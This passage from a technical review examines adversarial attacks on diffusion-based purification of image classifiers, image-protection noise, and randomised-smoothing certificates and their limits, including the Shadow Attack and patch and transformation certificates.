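One image is 0.39% of the sample, so the highest accuracy, 3.13%, is only eight images. The norm-bounded attack had left accuracy at 47.7% with DiffPure and 32.8% with GDMP on CIFAR-10 under the same 128-copy vote. Using an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not help either, as it classified only 0.78% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

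The ImageNet figures may be slightly too low. The published attack stops at the first wrong vote, and with only eight copies a vote can be wrong by chance. If each copy had a 30% chance of a wrong label, five or more of the eight would be wrong in about 6% of votes, but the chance of at least one wrong vote in fifty would be 95%. A fresh vote on the same image would then probably be right. This problem nearly disappears with 128 copies, and the CIFAR-10 results are almost as low.

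The claim that people would not notice the changes depends on the LPIPS threshold and on sample pictures in the paper, because Kassis and colleagues did not ask people to judge the images. They chose LPIPS because it had known thresholds, and they warn that too high a threshold would let visibly altered images count as successful attacks.

### Frequency or size

The filtered attack changes both the smoothness of the perturbation and the limit on its size. Testing the filtered attack under the old ℓ∞ limit and an attack without filters under the LPIPS limit would separate the effects of these two changes, but Kassis and colleagues report neither test. They also do not report the perturbations' norms or spectra.

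The norm-bounded attack also optimised through the purifier and could use any frequency, so every smooth perturbation within 8/255 was already available to it. If the filtered attack does better, its perturbations must exceed that limit, or its search must find effective perturbations that the norm-bounded attack's search misses.

Experiments by Sharma et al. suggest that restricting an attack to low frequencies can help its search on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. The filtered attack still reduced accuracy on purified CIFAR-10 images almost to zero, which suggests that larger changes mattered there.

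Results for StAdv, another attack without a norm limit, also suggest that the size of the changes explains why such attacks succeed. StAdv moves pixels short distances instead of changing their colours and, as with the smooth warp described earlier, the resulting pixel differences are mostly not low-frequency. Kassis and colleagues found that it also defeated every purified system under the majority vote. However, it visibly damaged the ImageNet pictures, and attacks on them failed at gentler settings. An attacker who is allowed to make large changes can therefore defeat purification without low frequencies, but may need them to keep the changes unobtrusive.

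An LPIPS limit can be stricter than a norm for fine noise and more generous for smooth changes. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured LPIPS for five kinds of noise that people can add to portraits to hinder AI imitation. All five obeyed the same ℓ∞ limit, but their average distances ranged from about 0.28 to 0.52 on the VGG version of LPIPS, which Kassis and colleagues also used. These distances are far above the 0.05 limit. Frequency and size are therefore linked under an LPIPS limit, because an attacker can make a larger change if it is smooth.

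"Low-frequency" is also only an approximate description of the attack. If *F* stands for the filters, the total perturbation is roughly

*x′* − *x* ≈ *F*(δ) + (*F*(*x*) − *x*)

The first part is the attacker's change after smoothing. The second is what the filters remove from the photograph itself, which is mostly fine detail. Without a measured spectrum, it is unclear how much each part contributes.

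The perturbation's larger size probably explains most of the improvement over the norm-bounded attack, while its smoothness lets it stay within the perceptual limit and survive purification at that size. This remains an inference until someone runs the two missing experiments.

### Frequency-based attacks that ignore the purifier

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about purification. Their attacker splits an ImageNet picture into waves and changes the strength of each wave, its phase, the pixel values, or a combination of these. The attack is called "frequency-based" because of how it makes the changes, which can fall at any frequency. They were mainly high-frequency for the convolutional network ResNet-50, but mainly at middle and low frequencies for ViT-B, a vision transformer, and Swin-B,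 a related design.

Purification with DiffPure's usual ImageNet noise level restored most of the lost accuracy. These are averages over five versions of the attack, in per cent:

| Classifier | Clean, unpurified | Attacked, unpurified | Clean, purified | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 65.6 |
| ViT-B | 80.5 | 0.9 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Swin-B | 84.6 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 77.3 |

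Amerehi and Healy did not optimise their attack through the purifier. Its loss contains only the classifier's output for the attacked image and a penalty on the ℓ2 distance from the original, and they purified the images after the attack was finished. Their results therefore show how purification performs against an attacker who does not know about it, while Kassis and colleagues tested an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

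The frequency model does not explain the ViT-B and Swin-B results, because it predicts that much of a coarse perturbation should survive purification. The likely reason for these results is that the attack penalises distance, which favours the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The attacked image therefore lies just across the classifier's decision boundary, and purification may move it back even if most of the perturbation remains. The Swin-B results fit this explanation. Accuracy on attacked images was 79.4% at a noise time of 0.1 and 78.7% at 0.125, so the lower noise time was already enough to undo the attack.

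### TARO and a model of the attacker's changes

*TARO* replies directly to the low-frequency attack. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, present a purifier that repeatedly corrects the received image instead of running the usual reverse process. At each step, it does the following:

1. It adds light noise to one copy of the current image and heavier noise to another.
2. A diffusion model estimates the clean image from each copy. The estimate from light noise, *u*₁, keeps more detail but may also keep more of the attack. The estimate from heavier noise, *u*₂, keeps mainly the broad structure.
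3. It moves the current image towards the target *u*₂ + γ(*u*₁ − *u*₂).

The value γ = 1.5 worked best against ℓ∞ attacks. If the more detailed estimate for a pixel is 120 and the smoother one is 110, the target is 110 + 1.5 × (120 − 110) = 125, which is beyond the more detailed estimate.

A combined version, TARO-2-AA, adds a component from AAOpt, a method the same two researchers published in 2025. AAOpt trains a second network on the perturbations of generated attacks. During purification, this network estimates how much the difference between the current image and the received one resembles an attack. The purifier searches for a natural image that differs from the received one by what looks like an adversarial perturbation.

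Wesego and Rooshenas ran the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10. In a second test, they made the attacked images for their version of DiffPure and passed them to the other purifiers:

| Purifier | Robust accuracy, direct attack | Robust accuracy, attack made for DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 0% | – |
| DiffPure | 0% | 0% |
| AAOpt | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| TARO-2-AA | 90.1% | 94.7% |

Both successful purifiers include the network trained on attacks. Wesego and Rooshenas do not report testing TARO without it on low-frequency attacks, so the results do not show that combining noise levels stops them. The frequency model gives reason to doubt that it does, because a coarse change largely survives both light and heavier noise, so it appears in both estimates and remains in the target.

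Without the additional network, TARO also did worse against ℓ2 attacks than against ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy was 69% at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 and 88% at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, even though the ℓ∞ limit allows perturbations with more than three times the ℓ2 norm. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that ℓ2 perturbations are smoother and spread over more of the image. A penalty on disagreement between the two estimates raised accuracy against the ℓ2 attack to 89%, but they did not test this version against the low-frequency attack either.

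The test may not have been strong enough to establish the 85% and 90% figures. It covered 64 images in each of three trials, with 100 attack steps and 20 random draws for each gradient. For a result near 90%, a sample of 64 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. AAOpt and TARO-2-AA differ by about three images, too few to rank the two methods.

Whether the attack uses complete gradients matters more. A purifier that optimises the image uses gradients to correct it, so an attacker has to differentiate through those gradients as well. Standard software omits this step by default, as with MimicDiffusion. Wesego and Rooshenas attacked CLIPure, another purifier that works by optimisation, with complete gradients. The robust accuracies of its two versions, previously reported as 91.1% and 88.0%, both fell to 0%.

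Their main tests of TARO nevertheless used a one-step approximation of the gradient, and they do not say which gradient the attacker used in the low-frequency test. They also ran AutoAttack with the full gradient on 128 images, under an ℓ∞ limit. TARO without the additional network kept 71.1% accuracy, well below the 88.3% in the main test, while TARO-2-AA kept 87.5%, about the same as before. This result is encouraging for the combined method, but the attack was norm-bounded and probably less suited to surviving purification.

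Knowledge of the defence also helped the direct attack surprisingly little. The attack reduced TARO-2-AA's accuracy to 90.1%, compared with 94.7% for images made to fool DiffPure. This could mean that the defence works, or that the attack failed to find image changes that would defeat it. Kassis and colleagues used 128 draws per gradient on CIFAR-10, over six times as many as the direct attack used.

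The results justify further work on purifiers that include a model of the attack, but they do not yet show that these purifiers are robust to low-frequency changes. A convincing test would need complete gradients, more draws and steps, and attacks unlike those the additional network was trained on.

### Conflicting advice from image protection

Research on protecting photographs reverses the usual roles of noise as the attack and purification as the defence. A person adds noise to a picture before publishing it, so that an AI system cannot edit or imitate it properly. Someone who wants to misuse the picture can then purify it to remove the protection.

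Yang and colleagues argue that purification has weak control over high frequencies. A diffusion model forms an image's broad structure while the image is still very noisy, and adds texture later. A purifier starts from the received image with only moderate noise, so the broad structure is already fixed. They conclude that an attack on the purifier itself can change only the fine detail the purifier generates.

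The AntiPure method makes small changes to an image that lead the diffusion model to predict too much fine detail in each patch. It also makes the model respond similarly at different noise levels, although each level needs a different correction. Both effects degrade the purified picture. A model later trained on several such pictures to generate new images of the same person also learns the flaws.

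Yang and colleagues tested this on celebrity portraits with a purifier that makes 40 light passes. Under the common noise schedule, each pass adds noise of only about 6 grey levels, compared with 66 for DiffPure on ImageNet. They scored how closely generated faces matched the real person. The score fell modestly, from 0.694 with unprotected photographs to 0.642 with the best earlier protection and 0.611 with AntiPure. They say the method may leave the person's identity intact while making the fakes easier to spot.

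More purification made AntiPure stronger. Between 10 and 40 passes, its similarity score fell from 0.636 to 0.599, while an earlier method's score rose from 0.602 to 0.639. Repeated purification weakened the earlier method's noise, but the flaws AntiPure causes come from the purifier's own output, so each pass can add to them.

In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) instead look for noise that purification will not remove. Anyone protecting a picture has to choose the noise before publication, without knowing which purifier someone might use later. Kim and colleagues found that existing protective noise, even when invisible, adds conspicuous power at high frequencies, where photographs have little. Their method divides the picture into regions and blurs the noise in each by a different amount, chosen so that the protected picture has nearly the same power spectrum as the original.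 Fine noise can remain in regions where it affects the overall spectrum less.

When each method was judged by its worst result over a range of purification techniques, BlurGuard kept up to 93% of its protective effect by a standard measure of image quality, while the best earlier method kept 48%.

The three methods want different things from the purifier:

| Method | Purifier known in advance? | What counts as success | Main frequencies |
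|---|---|---|---|
| DiffBreak's attack | Yes | A wrong label after purification | Low |
| AntiPure | Yes | Flaws in the purified picture | High |
| BlurGuard | No | Protective noise that still works after purification | Similar to the photograph's, so mostly low |

The frequency model can explain both kinds of result. The purified image closely follows the received one at low frequencies, so a coarse change passes through. Its high frequencies depend mostly on texture that the network generates, and an attacker who can influence the network can spoil that texture. AntiPure's success therefore does not imply that fine perturbations survive purification. Yang and colleagues also did not test whether the resulting flaws would change a classifier's label.

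Yang and colleagues also observed that SimAC, a protection method with smoother patterns, lost more of its effect under purification than the related method Anti-DreamBooth. They attribute this to the smoothness, which contradicts what Kim and colleagues found. But SimAC also chooses the noise levels for its optimisation differently, so smoothness may not be the cause. A pattern can also have smoother edges and still have most of its power at frequencies that the purifier removes. BlurGuard is the better comparison because it adds blurring to existing protection methods, although its blur varies across the picture and follows the photograph's spectrum.

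## Randomised smoothing and the limits of its certificate

The measured robustness of diffusion purifiers fell as researchers found better attacks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it comes with a proof that no perturbation within the certified radius can change the label, however the attacker finds it. How useful this guarantee is depends on the size of the radius and on what a certificate means for an image that someone has already altered.

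### From a vote to a radius

Randomised smoothing starts from any classifier *f*, the *base classifier*. The *smoothed classifier* *g* adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the label that *f* is most likely to give:

*g*(*x*) = the label *c* for which the probability of *f*(*x* + ε) = *c* is largest

In this section, pixel values run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.25 is about 64 grey levels. That is close to the noise DiffPure adds to ImageNet pictures.

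Earlier proofs for this procedure guaranteed smaller radii than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote alone can support. Let *p*A be the probability that *f* gives a noisy copy the leading label, A, and *p*B the probability that it gives the runner-up, B. The proof uses Φ(*z*), the share of the area under the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies to the left of *z*, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

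The argument runs as follows:

1. Treat each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The noisy copies of *x* then form a round cloud centred on *x*. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud by the ℓ2 length of δ, written ‖δ‖, and leaves the shape of the cloud unchanged.
2. The defender knows how *f* votes on the first cloud, but not on the second. To be safe, the defender considers every classifier that gives A to a share *p*A of the first cloud, and looks for the one that gives A to the smallest share of the second.
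3. This worst classifier withholds A from the points that are much more common in the second cloud than in the first. How much more common a point is depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side nearer to *x*.
4. Along any single direction, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For A's side to contain a share *p*A of the first cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*A) from *x*.
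5. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖. A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − ‖δ‖/σ) at worst.
6. By the same reasoning, B's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

A stays ahead for as long as the share in step 5 is larger than the one in step 6. Since Φ always increases, this means

Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + ‖δ‖/σ

Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius:

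*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Suppose σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1. Then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 would at worst reduce A's share from 90% to 61%, and A would still win the vote. If the remaining 10% is spread over several labels and the runner-up has 4%, the radius grows to about 0.76.

The proof holds for any *f*, including a network of any size or design, and even a random one. Cohen and colleagues also proved that *p*A and *p*B alone cannot give a larger guarantee. For every perturbation longer than *R*, some classifier with the same vote on the original image would change its label. The network in use may be much more robust than this worst case.

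### Counting votes and abstaining

Nobody can compute *p*A exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on *p*A that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
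4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second set of copies has to be new because a label that led the first set by luck would look stronger than it is if the same copies were reused. The program sets *p*B to 1 − *p*A rather than estimating it separately, which assumes that one rival gets every vote not proved to belong to A. The radius then simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(*p*A).

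When the winning class's share of the votes stays the same, taking more votes gives a larger certified radius. With σ = 0.5, winning 90 votes out of 100 gives a lower bound of 0.775 on the class's probability and a radius of 0.38. Winning 90,000 out of 100,000 raises the bound to 0.897 and the radius to 0.63, close to the 0.64 that a known probability of 0.9 would give.

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that *p*A is 1. After *n* votes that all agree, the 99.9% lower bound is 0.001 to the power 1/*n*, which puts a ceiling on the radius:

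| Noisy copies | Largest radius, at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues round the maximum certified radius for 100,000 copies to 4σ. Ten times as many copies would add only about half a σ, so a defender who wants a much larger radius has to add more noise.

Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. At that rate, according to *RRISE* (2026), the 50,000 images of the full test set would take over 1,500 hours on a GPU. That paper trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then calibrates the predicted radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as approximately linear near the image and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

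A system that outputs only a label, without a certificate, can use fewer noisy copies. It compares the counts of the two most common labels and abstains if chance could explain the gap. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per picture and abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

An attacker can also cause an abstention inside the certified radius, because the certificate rules out only a wrong label there, up to the small chance of a sampling error. A perturbation slightly shorter than *R* may reduce A's share to just over one half and raise B's to just under it. The ideal smoothed classifier would still return A, but a system that counts a few hundred votes would have too few to separate the two classes and would abstain.

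### Why frequency does not matter inside the radius

The noisy copies spread equally in every direction, and the worst-case boundary in step 3 can face any direction, so the guarantee depends only on a perturbation's ℓ2 length. It protects equally against a smooth brightness gradient, a one-pixel checkerboard and a change to a single pixel if they have the same length.

Blurring and diffusion purification work by removing the perturbation, and a coarse one mostly survives them. Randomised smoothing does not need to remove it. A coarse perturbation stays at full strength in every noisy copy, but it cannot change the label as long as it is shorter than *R*.

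The vote is clear only if the base classifier can recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. Yin and colleagues found that such training makes models worse on fog and low contrast. This can lower *p*A and therefore the radius, but it cannot invalidate a radius that the vote supports.

### How short the radius is

The limit of the certificate is the size of the changes it covers. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a small change to every value adds up to a considerable length:

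| Change | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| Every value raised by 1/255 | 1.5 |
| Typical low-frequency attack by Guo and colleagues, about 2 grey levels | 3.2 |
| Every value raised by 3/255 | 4.6 |
| Every value raised or lowered by 8/255 at random | 12.2 |
| A square of 16 by 16 pixels changed by half the pixel range | 13.9 |

With 100,000 copies, the radius cannot exceed 1.9 at σ = 0.5 or 3.8 at σ = 1. Few people would notice if the whole picture were brightened by three grey levels, yet that change exceeds both limits. The radius of 0.64 in the earlier example covers a uniform shift of less than half a grey level. If the change is confined to a square of 16 by 16 pixels, the same radius allows a shift of about 6 levels.

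Converting the certificate to an ℓ∞ limit shows the same problem. Guaranteeing the label against every perturbation of up to 4/255 on a picture of this size requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, which is the length of a perturbation that changes every value by the full amount. CIFAR-10 pictures have only 3,072 values, so a limit of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. Despite this loss, converted ℓ2 certificates are among the best available for ℓ∞ attacks, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

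Larger pictures have more values to change, but Cohen and colleagues argue that they also tolerate more noise. If a program averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels, independent noise shrinks to a quarter of its strength, so a picture with four times the width and height can carry four times the noise and remain about as recognisable. The radius can then be four times as large. But the same visible brightening now covers sixteen times as many values, so its length also grows fourfold. Higher resolution therefore brings little benefit against smooth changes.

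*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, describes the guarantee as one against additive perturbations. Any altered image, including one taken with a rotated camera, equals the original plus a pixel difference. The certificate does not cover a rotation because that difference is far longer than *R*.

### Denoising before the vote

A defender often has a good classifier that was not trained on noisy images. *Denoised smoothing* puts a denoising network in front of it and treats the two together as the base classifier *f*. The certificate still holds because the proof applies to any *f*.

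In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. They chose the noise time at which the relative noise, as defined for DiffPure, matches the noise used for smoothing. They rescaled the noisy image accordingly, ran the diffusion model and classified the result. To get a certificate, they repeated this for 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture and 100,000 of each CIFAR-10 picture. Diffusion models usually work on values from −1 to 1, so they halved the radii to express them on a scale from 0 to 1.

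Unlike DiffPure, their method runs the diffusion model only once per copy and takes its first estimate of the clean picture. This one-shot estimate is blurry but mostly faithful. The full reverse process adds fresh noise at each step and tends to add false sharp details, sometimes those of a different object. One-shot denoising was therefore more accurate as well as much faster. But on CIFAR-10, a more advanced multi-step method without added randomness did even better. At the highest noise level, it raised one classifier's accuracy on unattacked images from 35.8% to 53.8%.

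In the simplified frequency model, the one-shot estimate keeps as much of each wave as the full process does on average, so coarse perturbations should reach the classifier almost intact. The certificate accounts for this because it depends on the vote counts, not on how well the image is denoised.

Smoothing still considerably reduces accuracy on unattacked pictures. The classifier alone labelled 88.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly. With smoothing, accuracy fell to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.

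Wu, Ye and Gu (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise*, noted that DiffPure-style purification already begins by adding Gaussian noise. The reverse process and the classifier can therefore be treated together as a random base classifier, and a vote over enough purifications has the same certificate. In a small CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 copies per picture, this gave 44% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 40% for standard smoothing. Their formula omits the halving that Carlini and colleagues apply, so the comparison overstates their radii if their pixel values also ran from −1 to 1.

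Wu and colleagues did not certify their guided version, which uses the received image again during the reverse process. The proof assumes that every step after the noise is added depends on the image only through its noisy copy. Guidance breaks this assumption because it lets the attacker's image affect the output in other ways. The same objection applies to GDMP.

The certificate for unguided purification is consistent with the near-zero accuracies that Kassis and colleagues measured. At DiffPure's usual noise level for CIFAR-10, a unanimous vote of 128 copies would certify a radius of less than 0.3. A perturbation of 8/255 can be almost six times as long. The low-frequency attack was not even restricted to 8/255.

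### Certified accuracy since 2019

*Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies out to at least that radius. These are ImageNet results in per cent, each with the most favourable noise level for the radius:

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
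| 0.5 | 49 | 71.1 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 54.3 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 38.1 | 56 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 29.5 | 40 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 13.1 | 29 |

No single system achieves all the results in a column. At σ = 0.25, for instance, the 2022 system certified 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 but nothing at 1.0, because the largest radius it can certify with 10,000 noisy copies at that noise level is 0.8. A defender has to choose the noise level in advance and accept the lower accuracy that comes with a larger radius.

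The last column comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They observe that the diffusion model slightly misjudges the noise in a picture, so the classifier receives images unlike those it learned from. For each training picture, they look for noise that makes the denoised result especially misleading, then train the classifier on that result with the correct label.

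They tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, which leaves a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Their 74% at a radius of 0.5 is therefore not clearly better than the 71.1% of Carlini and colleagues, who used 1,000 pictures and a larger classifier. In their own paper's comparison, their method beats ordinary training on denoised pictures by one to seven points. Most of the apparently substantial improvement over the 2022 system at larger radii comes simply from training the classifier on denoised pictures.

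The main alternative to smoothing limits how quickly the network's scores can change. A function has *Lipschitz constant* *K* if moving the input by a distance *d* changes the output by at most *K* × *d*. If the correct label leads by a margin *m*, no perturbation shorter than *m*/*K* can overturn it. This certificate needs no noise or sampling and has no chance of error. The bounds on *K* for ordinary networks are so loose that *m*/*K* is too small to be useful, so researchers design networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs.

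In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet up to 8% better than that of earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* describes both approaches as state of the art for ℓ2 perturbations. The certified radii remain small under both. The best smoothing result certifies 29% of pictures at a radius of 3.0, but shifting every pixel by two grey levels at this resolution moves a picture farther than that.

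### The Shadow Attack

An attacker who exceeds the radius may be able to obtain a certificate for the wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built the Shadow Attack to do this. It sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation and instead penalises features that would make it conspicuous. The attacker chooses a wrong label and minimises

*L* + λ₁ · TV(δ) + λ₂ · *C*(δ) + λ₃ · *D*(δ)

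The weights λ set the strength of each penalty, and the four terms do different jobs:

- *L* is the classifier's error with respect to the chosen wrong label, averaged over hundreds of noisy copies. Lowering it makes more of the copies vote for that label.
- TV, the *total variation*, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation. It favours smooth changes.
- *C* measures the average change in each colour channel. Total variation alone would permit any uniform shift, since neighbouring pixels would still change equally.
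- *D* measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ. A low value means that the attack mostly lightens or darkens areas without tinting them.

In the stricter *one-channel* version, the attacker makes the same change to all three colours, so *D* is zero. The *three-channel* version allows small differences between the colours. Both usually produce coarse patches of light and shade.

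Ghiasi and colleagues ran 300-step attacks on Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers, using 400 noisy copies of the picture at each step. Among pictures on which the classifier did not abstain, the three-channel attack always found an adversarial example, and the one-channel attack succeeded on 98.5%. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan with soft shading over it as "hook".

The attacked pictures also received certificates, with these average radii:

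| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a defender who trusted images with larger radii would have trusted the attacked ones more. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as the general result, but the opposite was true in the two ImageNet rows with stronger noise. One possible reason is that the attack normally tries every wrong label and keeps the best result, but on ImageNet they tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels because a full search required too much computation. It is unknown whether a full search would have closed the gap in radii.

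The attack shows that large, smooth changes can make the wrong class win the vote over noisy copies of an image. It does not show that smoothness is the reason, because the attacker could also exceed the certified size. Smoothness mainly makes such large changes harder to notice, much as it does in the low-frequency attack on purification. How noticeable they are is partly a subjective judgement based on the sample pictures.

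### A true certificate for a wrong label

Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the certificate for an attacked picture is correct. It guarantees that every image within *R* of *the image received* gets the same label. It does not show whether that label is right or whether someone altered the picture before it arrived.

If the classifier labels the original image *x* "swan" with a radius of 0.47 and the attacked image *x′* "hook" with a radius of 0.65, then it labels every image within 0.47 of *x* "swan" and every image within 0.65 of *x′* "hook". No image can have both labels, so the two regions cannot overlap, and *x* and *x′* must be at least 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12 apart. Both certificates are true, and the attacker has moved the image out of the first region and well into the second.

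On a CIFAR-10 picture, a distance of 1.12 corresponds to a uniform shift of about five grey levels, which is easy to overlook but larger than either certificate covers.

Certified accuracy also remains a valid measurement despite the Shadow Attack. Researchers who report 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 start with unaltered test pictures whose labels they know, and no change smaller than 0.5 to a certified picture can alter the label the classifier gives it. The attack defeats a different use of certificates, in which an operator receives an unknown picture and treats a large radius as evidence that the label is correct.

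Lipschitz certificates have the same limitation, since they also describe a region around the received image. Ghiasi and colleagues used the attack against a defence that computes ℓ∞ certificates by tracking possible errors through each layer, so removing the sampling does not solve the problem. The certificate also applies to the classifier as already trained, so guarantees against poisoned training data require a separate method.

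### Certificates for brightness, rotation and deformation

A defender who expects large but structured changes can apply the same proof to the quantity that the attacker controls. If the attacker can only raise or lower the brightness of the whole picture by some amount *b*, the defender classifies many copies with random brightness shifts and no pixel noise. The proof then works in one dimension and gives a certified range for *b*.

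If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 20 grey levels and 90% of the copies get the leading label, the label cannot change for any shift below 20 × 1.28, or about 26 levels. At 224 by 224 pixels, a 26-level shift has an ℓ2 length of 39, ten times the largest radius that pixel noise with σ = 1 can certify. The certificate reaches further because all the randomness is in one direction, which barely affects what the picture shows.

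*Transformation-specific smoothing* (TSS), from 2021, develops this idea for different image transformations, and DeformRS applies it to deformations. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) lists TSS among several smoothing methods for changes other than small pixel noise. For all such certificates, the defender needs to know in advance which transformation the attacker will use. A certificate for brightness does not cover a small rotation. It also does not cover a brightened picture with a little added pixel noise, unless the defender has certified that combination.

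The proof also requires that two successive changes of the same kind combine into a single larger change of that kind. Brightness shifts of 10 and 15 levels add up to 25, as long as no pixel reaches black or white. If the first shift pushes pixels past the end of the range, it destroys information that the second cannot restore.

Rotation is harder to certify because turning a digital picture by 5 degrees and then by 10 does not give exactly the same pixels as turning it by 15. Each rotation interpolates values between the original pixels and may cut off the corners. A valid certificate must bound the resulting error, for instance by showing that it falls within an ordinary certified ℓ2 radius.

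The method can handle colour changes that a few numbers describe, such as one shift for each colour channel. The colour attack that defeated the CLIP repair of Nie and colleagues used flexible curves, so a certificate against it would need more parameters. Deformations range from a rotation, which has one parameter, to a warp that moves every pixel separately. Certifying against attackers with more freedom requires a classifier that tolerates more randomness, and the problem begins to resemble pixel noise again.

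### Certificates against patches

A patch changes a small part of the picture as strongly as the attacker likes. Its ℓ2 length is therefore large, but it leaves most of the picture untouched, so a defender can use a vote across different parts of the picture. One version of this approach, *(de)randomised smoothing*, uses no randomness. It classifies each narrow part of the picture separately, then takes a vote over all the parts.

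For example, a classifier could be shown a picture 224 pixels wide one vertical band of 25 columns at a time. A band starts at every column, wrapping around at the edge, and the classifier casts one vote per band, for a total of 224 votes. A patch 16 pixels wide can touch at most 16 + 25 − 1 = 40 of these bands. In the worst case, all 40 votes switch from the correct label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 80. If the correct label leads by more than 80 votes, the patch cannot change the result, wherever the attacker puts it and whatever it shows.

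This certificate would cover the 16 by 16 pixel square in the earlier table, which lies far outside any practical ℓ2 radius. It would also cover a small printed word or recognisable object of that width, if the rest of the picture was unchanged. But the defender must know the maximum patch size and the number of patches, and the classifier must recognise an object from a thin slice of it. Faint shading over the whole picture touches every band, so the certificate gives no protection against the Shadow Attack's smooth changes.

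### Votes over generated views

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces noise with realistic variation in viewing angle. It classifies images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from reflected radio waves. A vehicle's appearance in these images depends strongly on the direction of the radar. A diffusion-based generator takes the received image and its known viewing angles and produces images of the same vehicle from other, randomly chosen angles. A classifier labels each view, and the system returns the most frequent label.

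They tested this on pictures of ten types of ground vehicle. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with ten generated views and the lightest of three levels of Gaussian noise. The last attack adds three artificial reflections that could plausibly come from real objects:

| Test | No defence | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.002 | Generated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0 | 99.5 | 94.7 |
| PGD with a limit of 0.005 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.2 |
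| Three added reflections | 30.5 | 27.6 | 85.6 |

The comparison with Gaussian noise is not very informative. A standard deviation of 0.002 is half a grey level, and with the 100 noisy copies used it could certify a radius of only about 0.003. The PGD perturbations can have an L2 length of 0.64 on pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. With σ = 0.01, accuracy on unattacked pictures dropped to 28.9%, which suggests the classifier was not trained on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues treat such training as essential.

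Brignac and colleagues do not provide a certificate for the vote over views, and the proof above would not supply one because it requires random variation in what the attacker changes. Here the viewing angle varies, but the attacker changes the pixels, and the generator receives all the pixels for every view. Guided purification has the same problem.

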